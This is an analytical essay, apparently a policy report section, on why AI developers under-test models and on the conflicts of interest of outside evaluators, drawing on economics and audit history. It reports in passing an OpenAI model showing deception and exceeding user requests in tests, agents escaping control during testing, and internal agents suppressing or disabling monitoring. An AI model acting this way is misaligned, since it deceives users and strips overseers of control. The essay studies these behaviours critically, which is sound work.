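Tests also leave a written record that could be used against the developer in a lawsuit. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses them of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company. A company can't be accused of ignoring a warning it never received, which gives it a reason to restrict testing. This is a particular problem for AI developers because models are hard to repair, so a developer that tests thoroughly may launch with many known flaws that it has only partly fixed.

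### Why developers look for too few flaws

The economist Steven Shavell analysed the general problem in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), long before anyone applied it to AI. He observed that a company usually knows more than a regulator about the risks of its own activities, which is a reason to let the company choose its precautions and make it pay for any harm. This works badly if the company couldn't afford to pay for all the harm or if the victims are unlikely to sue, because the company will then take too little care and spend too little on finding out how much care it should take.

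Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a serious flaw, which would do $100 million of harm. A test that is certain to find the flaw costs $2 million, and repairing it would cost $20 million, including the delay. For society as a whole, the test is worth running, because a 10% chance of avoiding $100 million of harm for $20 million is worth $8 million. But if the developer would have to pay for only 30% of the harm, while customers and other people bore the rest, the test would give it a 10% chance of spending $20 million to save $30 million. That chance is worth only $1 million to the developer, which is less than the test costs, so it doesn't run the test.

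A developer may sincerely welcome reports of flaws that it would never have paid to look for, because it benefits from fixing a flaw that a volunteer found for free.

Competition over release dates can remove even the incentive to repair a known flaw. If a rival is about to launch, the delay might cost the developer another $15 million in lost customers. That raises the cost of the repair to $35 million, which is more than the developer's $30 million share of the harm, so it would launch even if it knew about the flaw. Most of the extra $15 million isn't a loss to society, because the customers go to the rival, but the developer counts all of it when deciding whether to launch.

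Now suppose a court would make the developer pay for 50% of the harm if a report proved the developer had known about the flaw. The developer would then repair any flaw it learned of, but would rather not learn of one. The table shows its expected costs if the outside test is free.

| Situation | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Repair costs $20 million; developer pays 30% of the harm | $3.0 million | $2.0 million |
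| Rival about to launch, so repair costs $35 million | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Rival about to launch; developer pays 50% if it knew, 30% if not | $3.0 million | $3.5 million |
| Rival about to launch; developer pays 50% whether or not it knew | $5.0 million | $3.5 million |

If the developer pays more only for flaws it knew about, a free test costs it half a million dollars on average, so it does better by keeping testers out. Shavell addressed this problem in 1992 in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. A company can benefit from not knowing about a risk if courts judge it only by what it knew. It has a reason to look for risks if courts judge it by what it should have found out, or make it pay regardless of fault.

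Real developers can't reliably quantify any of this, and the people who run them may care about harm they could never be made to pay for. Developers' written policies still suggest that the incentives matter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

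Most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had yet identified. One would expect a company to do less of this work if others bear the harm. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors. If a company is allowed to relax a safeguard because a rival has launched without it, the rival can later use the same excuse, and standards fall at both companies.

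The science of AI risk is young, which explains some of the low scores. But a company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, so most could do much better by adopting practices already in use. The scores cover only what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

### The pressure on in-house testers

An in-house tester has no rival to beat, but she is probably paid partly in shares, which rise if the company's products do well. Managers can see who got a product out on time, but not the accident that her objection prevented. Nobody has to order her to keep quiet, because she can avoid an argument by rating a borderline result as medium rather than high.

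Owning shares in a company can influence employees even after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms.

Companies mainly try to offset these pressures by separating people who judge the risk from those who want to launch. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. This gives a worried tester somewhere to take her findings, but the final decision still rests with people who are also responsible for the company's growth.

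Banks and airlines often have a senior risk officer and internal auditors who check whether staff follow the rules. Among the 12 AI developers, Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described in detail anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

Outside evaluators can also strengthen the position of in-house testers. A manager may dismiss one employee's worry as excessive caution, but this is harder to do when an outside team reports the same problem, especially if that team can publish its findings.

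### Choosing what the public sees

A developer can give a flattering picture of a model without falsifying anything. Suppose it knows three competent evaluators, one of whom tends to write negative reports. It can invite only the other two, and both will write honest reports. The developer also decides what goes into the system card, the document published with a model that describes how it was tested. OpenAI says it "regularly" publishes outside assessments, which may not mean all of them, so readers can't tell how many it left out or what those found.

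The best-known evidence of selective reporting in AI concerns popularity rather than safety. It comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and developers advertise high ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found that a few developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

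Publishing only the highest-rated of several versions raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points. A single version's rating will be right on average, but the highest of 27 will be about 20 points too high. If some versions really are better, part of the higher score reflects a better model, but outsiders can't tell how much is luck.

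Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models had together received 29.7%. A developer can use such data to train its models on the kind of question the site's users ask. In the researchers' experiment, training on such data improved a model's results on similar questions by up to 112%.

Ion Stoica, one of the site's founders, told TechCrunch that the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. The site's operators argued that any developer could submit more versions, so those that submitted fewer weren't treated unfairly. They also saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public couldn't use. They have a point about the individual scores, but readers could allow for luck if they knew how many versions the developer had tried. Many of the researchers who wrote the study worked at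 Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they had a stake too.

Developers could do the same with safety tests, by trying several checkpoints or sets of instructions and publishing the lowest failure rate. Medical researchers faced a similar problem with drug trials, and many now register a trial before it starts, so others can notice if the results never appear. A developer could announce its tests in advance and afterwards report how many versions it had tried.

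### A shelved model

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due in October in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). OpenAI had already described it as state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity and several other fields. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception in tests. It was also willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

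OpenAI gave up a launch because of its own safety tests, which is evidence against the idea that developers test only for show. However, OpenAI would have borne an unusually large share of the harm in this case. Customers who let an agent work on their code suffer directly if it deceives them, and they can cancel their subscriptions. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny, since California announced an investigation of the company that same month. It might have found the decision harder if the flaw had mainly endangered people other than its customers.

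The Wall Street Journal reported the decision before OpenAI confirmed it, and the public cannot know whether other models did as badly in tests and came out anyway. The delay was also fairly short, as OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Three dismissals

On October 2, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the dismissals and said that some material may have gone to an outside safety organisation. On October 9, OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found that the three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what the three had done.

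ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes a letter that the researchers had posted to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

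Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while giving investigators what they need, especially if the company wrote the rule with competitors in mind. An outsider would need to know which policy the researchers broke, what they shared, and whether OpenAI had overlooked similar conduct by other staff to judge the case. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the messages, but it could still let someone independent read them and report a conclusion.

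Whoever is right, an employee who is unsure whether she may answer a question from METR now has a strong reason to say nothing. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals, inside and outside the company, had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside monitors, who will learn much less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

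Two episodes are weak evidence about any company's motives. They are consistent with a developer that will accept a bad test result and the lost sales that follow, but wants to control who learns the details.

### What the California suit could change

On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of putting growth and speed ahead of safety. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, in breach of the Unfair Competition Law, and that its testing is a public nuisance. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to the allegations reported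 in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson said California's suit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, as quoted by Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, but OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

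In an argument close to Shavell's, the state says that internet users shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. If the state wins, OpenAI will have to bear more of that cost itself. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty violations would come to $400,000, but if the court counted one for each of a million customers who had read a misleading promise, the total would be $5 billion. The state is also asking for restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders that could change how OpenAI tests its models.

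Other developers' lawyers will notice that some of Bonta's evidence came from OpenAI itself. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's disclosure in October that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A cautious lawyer might conclude that OpenAI should have published less, and advise clients to put fewer findings in writing or to keep outside evaluators away from the most awkward ones.

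That advice would carry its own risk, because the state is also using the undisclosed incidents against OpenAI. If the court holds that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, whatever its staff knew, developers will have more reason to look for flaws and to let others look. If it relies mainly on what OpenAI wrote down, they will have more reason to avoid finding flaws. The deception claims concern a gap between what OpenAI promised and what it did, which a developer can close by testing more carefully or by promising less.

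## What outside researchers gain and whom they depend on

If a developer keeps outside evaluators away on a cautious lawyer's advice, a consultancy loses a client and a non-profit loses the access it needs for the work its donors fund. "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts," Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI who founded an auditing institute, said of developers to Fortune (2026). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes two usual arrangements, in which a developer either lets evaluators in voluntarily or hires them. The developer controls the terms of both, so evaluators have good reason to stay friendly with the companies they test.

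### What each group works for

Commercial evaluators need repeat business, so they look for the flaws a client has asked about, preferably with tests they can sell again to the next client. They aren't paid to find flaws outside the brief, and reporting one may start an argument. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complained to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that many evaluations concentrate on performance and never measure how often a model writes insecure code. He may well be right, but Booz Allen could presumably benefit from the complaint by selling the missing tests.

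Non-profits need donors, and most also need access to developers' systems. METR describes its purpose as finding out whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. People who donate for that reason would be puzzled by a study of chatbots that give bad advice on minor legal matters. Donors also like to see results. NPR reported that METR's November assessment of Anthropic raised alarm in the field and led to calls for new regulation. A non-profit that studied a duller problem equally well might struggle to fund its next study.

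Academics need results that reviewers consider new. A doctoral student can publish a new way to jailbreak a model more easily than a check of whether last year's jailbreaks still work, even though the public might learn more from the check. She also has a reason to study a model with open weights, even if few people use it, because it won't change during peer review. If she finds nothing wrong, she may have no paper. Academics depend on developers less than most evaluators do, but some use free credits from developers and some hope to work for them.

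Bounty hunters depend on payouts, which usually go only to the first person who reports a flaw within the scheme's scope. Suppose a hunter can spend a week looking for an obscure flaw, with a 10% chance of earning $15,000, or a familiar kind, with a 50% chance of earning $4,000. The obscure flaw would earn him $1,500 on average and the familiar one $2,000, so he looks for the familiar one even if the other is far more dangerous. Because rewards rise with severity, he also has a reason to exaggerate how serious a flaw is, while a consultant who wants another contract is tempted to understate it.

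Government institutes depend on politicians for money and on companies for access to models before launch. UK AISI lists two benefits of independent evaluation: freedom from conflicts of interest, including in the choice of risks to study, and constructive partnership with developers. These could conflict if an institute wants to publish something that its partner would rather keep quiet. Ministers also influence what institutes study. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its American counterpart dropped "safety" from its name that June.

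### When leniency pays

An evaluator can be lenient without writing anything false. She can call a borderline flaw moderate, put it on page 40, or recommend further study. An evaluator who cares only about money gains from doing so if:

**added chance of losing the client × value of future work > chance of being caught × penalty**

Only the added chance of losing the client counts, because the client might leave anyway. In an invented example, a consultancy finds a borderline flaw a month before a launch. It hopes for $5 million of future work from the client, and calling the flaw serious would raise the chance of losing that work by 40 percentage points. Calling it minor carries a 5% chance that someone later exposes the leniency, which would cost the consultancy $10 million in damages and lost business. Strictness therefore costs $2 million on average (0.4 × $5 million) and leniency costs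 $0.5 million (0.05 × $10 million), so the consultancy is on average $1.5 million better off being lenient.

| Change to the arrangement | Average cost of strictness | Average cost of leniency |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | $2.0 million | $0.5 million |
| The client has no say in who tests it next time | $0 | $0.5 million |
| A second team repeats some tests, raising the chance of being caught to 30% | $2.0 million | $3.0 million |
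| The penalty doubles to $20 million | $2.0 million | $1.0 million |

Doubling the penalty isn't enough. It would have to exceed $40 million, which a small consultancy could not pay, so the threat would be only partly credible. Repeating some of the tests works much better in this example, but a second team needs access to the same model and records. A developer that redacts the evidence behind a report also makes leniency harder to catch.

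An evaluator who takes no money faces the same calculation, with future access in place of future fees. A non-profit whose whole programme depends on seeing unreleased models could lose more by displeasing a developer than a consultancy with 500 other clients would.

Most evaluators care about more than money, and many could earn more by working for a developer. But honest people can still give a client the benefit of the doubt more often than they realise. Auditors in older industries can help show how much the incentives matter in practice.

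### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test new rules for two years on 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random. The other 240 stayed under the old rules.

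Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at a random selection of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%, and many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference did not come from picking more honest firms.

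Emissions also fell at the factories under the new rules, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. This is the more important result for AI, because accurate reports are of limited use to the public if companies carry on as before.

The trial changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. There are also several reasons to expect less from copying it in AI:

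- A chimney gives off a measurable amount of dust, and a technician can measure it again. Two competent evaluators can read the same evidence about a model's intentions and honestly disagree.
- Gujarat had hundreds of factories and plenty of auditors. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and a lottery among two or three qualified evaluators would not surprise anybody.
- The factories faced a regulator that could punish them. A developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can often decline the evaluation.
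- Gujarat's auditors had been reporting falsely on a huge scale, and nobody has shown anything similar among AI evaluators, so there may be less to improve.

Some of the trial's methods could still work. Developers can build models with a known dangerous ability, so a regulator could ask for one, give it to evaluators without telling them what was wrong, and see who reported the flaw. This would test the evaluators' skill, and perhaps their honesty too if they believed the model came from an ordinary client.

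### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit ratings resemble AI evaluations more closely in some of these respects. A rating is a judgement about a rare event, a borrower's failure to repay, and a few agencies issued most ratings. Before the financial crisis, banks that bundled mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. A bank that disliked one agency's preliminary opinion could go to another.

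The results were poor. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its highest rating to an average of 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities given that rating in 2006.

This alone doesn't prove that the fees were to blame, but an older change in who paid is better evidence. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's charged investors for its bond ratings, though Moody's had already begun charging the companies that issued the bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it. After it switched to charging issuers, as Moody's did, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated among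 bonds that were expected to bring in larger fees or had weaker credit.

Incentives were probably only part of the credit rating agencies' problem in 2008. The agencies had little data on newer kinds of mortgage, and they badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. Many bankers made the same mistake with their employers' money. An agency paid by a charity would still have given out far too many top ratings if it had used the same assumptions. AI evaluators therefore have to watch for mistaken beliefs they share with a client, as well as for the influence of the client's money.

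### How three evaluators protect their independence

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have all worked with developers, but they fund that work in quite different ways. METR describes its funding on its website. Apollo published its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), and Transluce published its own in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, which it last updated in November 2026.

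| | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None from AI companies, and no donations from frontier companies' employees | Generally asks for market-rate pay, never dependent on the result | Allows paid evaluations if disclosed, but had done none by November 2026 |
| Equity and other interests | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off its evaluation | Owns no shares in developers; keeps staff with a significant interest off the evaluation, including interests held through a spouse |
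| Free computing | Accepts "significant free tokens" | Bars miscellaneous grants from developers it evaluates; no specific rule on computing | Accepts it and discloses it in the research that used it |
| Products | Lists no income from products | Builds tools for monitoring AI agents | May sell products to developers, some of which have used its tools |

METR has the strictest rule on money, though its rule used to be looser. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half of its funding. She listed this among METR's conflicting incentives, along with free access to models, which METR still accepts.

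Free access can be worth a lot of money. Suppose an evaluator raises $5 million a year and also receives free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, that would otherwise cost $2 million. Developers would be supplying two-sevenths of its resources, but its accounts would show no income from them. METR probably cannot avoid this dependence entirely, since it has to run the models to test them, and if it paid full price, it would be giving donors' money to the developers. But METR also uses the tokens for general research and engineering, which makes it more dependent on free access than if it used them only for evaluations.

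Transluce has a larger financial tie to developers. According to its policy, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as personal donations without conditions. It received nothing from the companies themselves. People who fund scrutiny of their own employer presumably want that scrutiny, and Transluce does not let funders control what it publishes. However, employees of AI companies often hold shares in them, and Transluce would suffer if the donors who provide this 38% of its revenue all stopped giving. Under the policy, donors also count as a developer's employees only if they worked there when they donated. Transluce would not have to include in the 32% a gift from someone who had left Anthropic a month earlier with a large shareholding.

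Transluce deserves credit for publishing a figure that is bound to attract criticism. Few people would have guessed it, and readers can now take it into account when reading Transluce's findings about either company.

Apollo defends payment by developers as the way to build an evaluation industry like those in other fields. FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety organisation, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, to avoid subsidising them. This is a good reason to charge, because when a charity tests a rich company's system for free, donors cover one of the company's business costs. But a company can pay for a test without choosing the tester or paying them directly, as happened with Gujarat's central fund.

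Apollo has also changed from a sponsored non-profit project into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained in January that it expected demand to outgrow what a non-profit could supply. It raised money from investors and set up a separate team to build products, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents for dangerous behaviour. Its first target customers are companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents. Two seats on a future six-person board are reserved for directors who are independent of Apollo and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first of these directors is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign the company's non-disparagement terms when he left.

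Selling products to the companies it evaluates would give Apollo another reason to keep them happy. Apollo's rules forbid grants and investments from those companies outside its evaluation contracts, but a subscription to a monitoring tool is not a grant or an investment. Accounting firms have faced the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit.

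A monitoring business also gives Apollo a reason to emphasise danger, since companies have little reason to monitor AI agents they believe are safe. These pressures don't necessarily cancel out, because an evaluator with products to sell could find that AI agents in general are alarming but that a particular customer has them well under control. There is no evidence that Apollo has done this, and it was studying scheming long before it had anything to sell. Its separate product team may help, but would help more if Apollo also refused to sell to any developer it was currently evaluating.

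### Goodfire and a rival's money

The AI Evaluator Forum, which published the embedding letter, also has a standard for independence, called AEF-1. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so evaluators declare themselves independent using a standard that evaluators wrote. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares AEF-1 with the rules of medical and scientific journals and finds several gaps.

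AEF-1 forbids only the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, so a competitor could control it without breaking that rule. In April 2025, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is now one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. Under AEF-1, Goodfire would have to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it. Bak-Coleman doesn't allege that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and the public announcements don't suggest it.

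An evaluator part-owned by a developer's rival would, if anything, be tempted to judge that developer too harshly. This matters less in Goodfire's case because it is working mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who can check its analysis against their own models. The greater worry is for OpenAI, because a company part-owned by its main competitor would be working with its models. Under a sensible rule used by American cardiologists, an expert with ties to a company whose product competes with the one under discussion may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

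AEF-1 also requires little disclosure of past or upcoming jobs. Evaluators have to say whether anyone on the team currently works for the developer or a direct competitor, but someone who left such a job last month, or has an offer to start one next month, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. According to Bak-Coleman, who cites METR's own disclosures, one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR therefore disclosed more than the AEF-1 question required, but a reader might reasonably ask why that person stayed on the team.

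### A benchmark with a silent sponsor

Disclosure of funding helps only if it comes in time. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The following month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved under 2%. Epoch AI revealed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Epoch AI had agreed in its contract not to say so earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known.

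OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI held back. OpenAI agreed verbally not to train models on the problems or solutions. Epoch AI admitted that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors about the arrangement.

The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The December result came from a different version with more computing power, and the set of problems had also changed, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated. To Epoch AI's credit, it published this score even though OpenAI had been its sponsor. The secrecy about OpenAI's involvement still did harm, because for a month mathematicians and readers thought no developer had been involved in the test and had no reason to ask who had seen the answers.

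### Friends and shared beliefs

An evaluator whose finances are in perfect order may still be testing her friends' work. METR has written that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers the question with a flat no. Gyges compares METR's staff with accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

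In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. METR, for example, has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Much of that fund's money has come from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about an oil industry inspected by groups with similar links to BP and Shell.

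The comparison is a little unfair to METR, which refuses money from the companies and their current employees. An investor who worries about AI catastrophe might also want METR to be tough on Anthropic, even if that hurt his investment. But Bak-Coleman is mostly concerned with whether the public can trust the arrangement. In its own policy, METR instructs staff to imagine publishing every conflict in full and to ask whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. Many reasonable people would trust it at least somewhat less after learning that the evaluators and the evaluated share an office.

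Many of these people also share the philosophy of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most serious risks. Its donors paid for much of the early work on AI safety, and some of its members went to work for developers while others became evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues warn of "ideological capture" as well as capture by industry. Two of them work for Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company, and would gain from a broader idea of what evaluators should test, but the warning is still reasonable.

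In September 2026 this became a political issue. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies, and that critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that it takes no money from the leading developers and that Christiano joined only after the investigation ended. The couple may still have discussed the board seat before then, but neither METR nor Curi suggests that it affected the investigation.

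The criticisms of METR imply opposite biases. If it is too close to Anthropic, it is likely to find too few problems, whereas if its staff are convinced that AI will destroy humanity, it is likely to find too many. Both criticisms could be right about different questions, since an evaluator might exaggerate the danger of AI in general while trusting friends who are building it. Some critics also have commitments of their own. The White House favours letting the industry police itself, and Bak-Coleman dismisses predictions that AI is poised to destroy humanity as "crank claims".

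METR's published work doesn't look especially lenient. METR said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold, and it told readers how much of the evidence Anthropic had removed. This is fairly good evidence that METR doesn't simply protect its friends, though readers can't tell how many criticisms were softened before publication.

Shared beliefs are harder to detect because their main effect is that nobody runs certain tests. Suppose in-house testers and outside evaluators both think scheming is the main danger. They may test for it thoroughly and argue fiercely over the results, but still both miss a flaw that makes a model unreliable for elderly users. In Littlewood and Miller's model, their miss rates have a high covariance. Hiring evaluators from other fields might reduce this problem, but banning job offers and gifts would not.

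### Could anyone else do the work?

AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at the leading developers are well suited to evaluating their models. They are partly right. To judge whether a training run rewarded deception, an evaluator needs to know what a normal run looks like, and few people outside the leading developers have seen one. People who work at those developers can also earn a great deal by staying. Barnes has said that fundraising limits METR's hiring, particularly as AI companies' pay rises. A non-profit that also turned away everyone with a friend at Anthropic would have very few applicants.

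But an evaluation involves several jobs, and only some of them need this experience. A statistician from the pharmaceutical industry could check whether 2,000 transcripts were a fair sample. A bank examiner would know how to tell whether a company had followed its own procedures, or whether a manager was avoiding a question. Anthropic chose Accenture, so it evidently thinks a large consulting firm can do some of the work. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes nine criteria for choosing who should develop a test, and uses them to find organisations that are both capable and suitable. An expert can be highly capable of designing a test but unsuitable to write its conclusions because she would be judging her former colleagues.

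Developers are also partly responsible for the shortage of outsiders who can read training records. People learn to do this by working with the records, and until recently developers rarely shared them. Each outsider who spends four months inside OpenAI gains this experience, which makes the next team easier to recruit.

Even a real shortage of skilled evaluators doesn't justify having no rules about conflicts of interest. Suppose 300 people could lead an embedded evaluation, and 45 of them have worked for OpenAI in the past two years. A two-year cooling-off period would bar them from evaluating OpenAI and leave 255. The 45 could still advise the team or evaluate other developers, although having a recent OpenAI employee evaluate Anthropic would raise the problem of rivalry again. Nuclear inspectors are scarce too, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still limits how long one may stay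 at a single plant and restricts the shares its staff may own. OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so the company apparently thinks such rules are possible despite the shortage of experts.

The argument from skill is weakest for choosing what to test. A nurse or benefits adviser who has never seen a training run may know which mistakes would hurt the people she works with. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers, rather than evaluators, to decide which systems need independent checks, based on how severe and reversible the harm could be and how vulnerable the affected people are.

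## Whether evaluation research studies the harms people suffer

Who chooses the tests would matter less if evaluators already studied the harms people suffer. Whether they do depends partly on why they are evaluating a model. They may want to understand how models behave, rank them, show that a developer has kept a rule or a promise, or reduce harm. A study can serve the first three purposes well without reducing harm.

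A model can score well on BBQ, a common test of social bias, and still harm a job applicant. BBQ uses questions about short made-up scenes. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. Suppose a university team runs BBQ on 20 models and ranks them. It learns that newer models are better at declining to guess, which is a real finding about how they behave. The developer of the top model publishes its score, and an employer that requires a bias test from its suppliers accepts it. The employer then uses the model to sort job applications. The model marks down a woman because of a two-year gap in her work history, and she doesn't get an interview. BBQ didn't test how the model treats such gaps. To help her, someone would have to test the employer's system with pairs of applications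 that differ only in the gap, and the employer would have to act on the result.

BBQ may not even be a very good test of bias. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that ranking models by BBQ accuracy gives results closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result developers report with new commercial models.

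Research that only improves understanding still has value, since learning why a model reproduces a stereotype may help someone fix it years later. But a large number of papers on bias doesn't show that bias is harming people less.

### Incidents, papers and policies

Piao and colleagues compared the vendor policies they had collected with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database and with papers from four security conferences. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation another 15%, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about these kinds of content. OpenAI appeared most often in the misinformation incidents, and its policy put misinformation "strictly out of scope".

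Security researchers mostly studied problems other than those behind the incidents. Over half of the papers dealt with adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that make a model go wrong), poisoning (planting bad examples in a model's training data) or model extraction (copying a model by querying it). Model theft and adversarial examples accounted for less than 10% of the incidents.

People who study discrimination mostly publish outside the four security conferences, so we can't tell from those conferences what evaluation researchers as a whole work on. The policies also cover more of the incidents than the 5% suggests. Their technical categories correspond to incident types that made up 29% of the total, and privacy made up another 11%. But one of the technical types, "lack of capability or robustness", presumably includes many failures that no bounty hunter could report.

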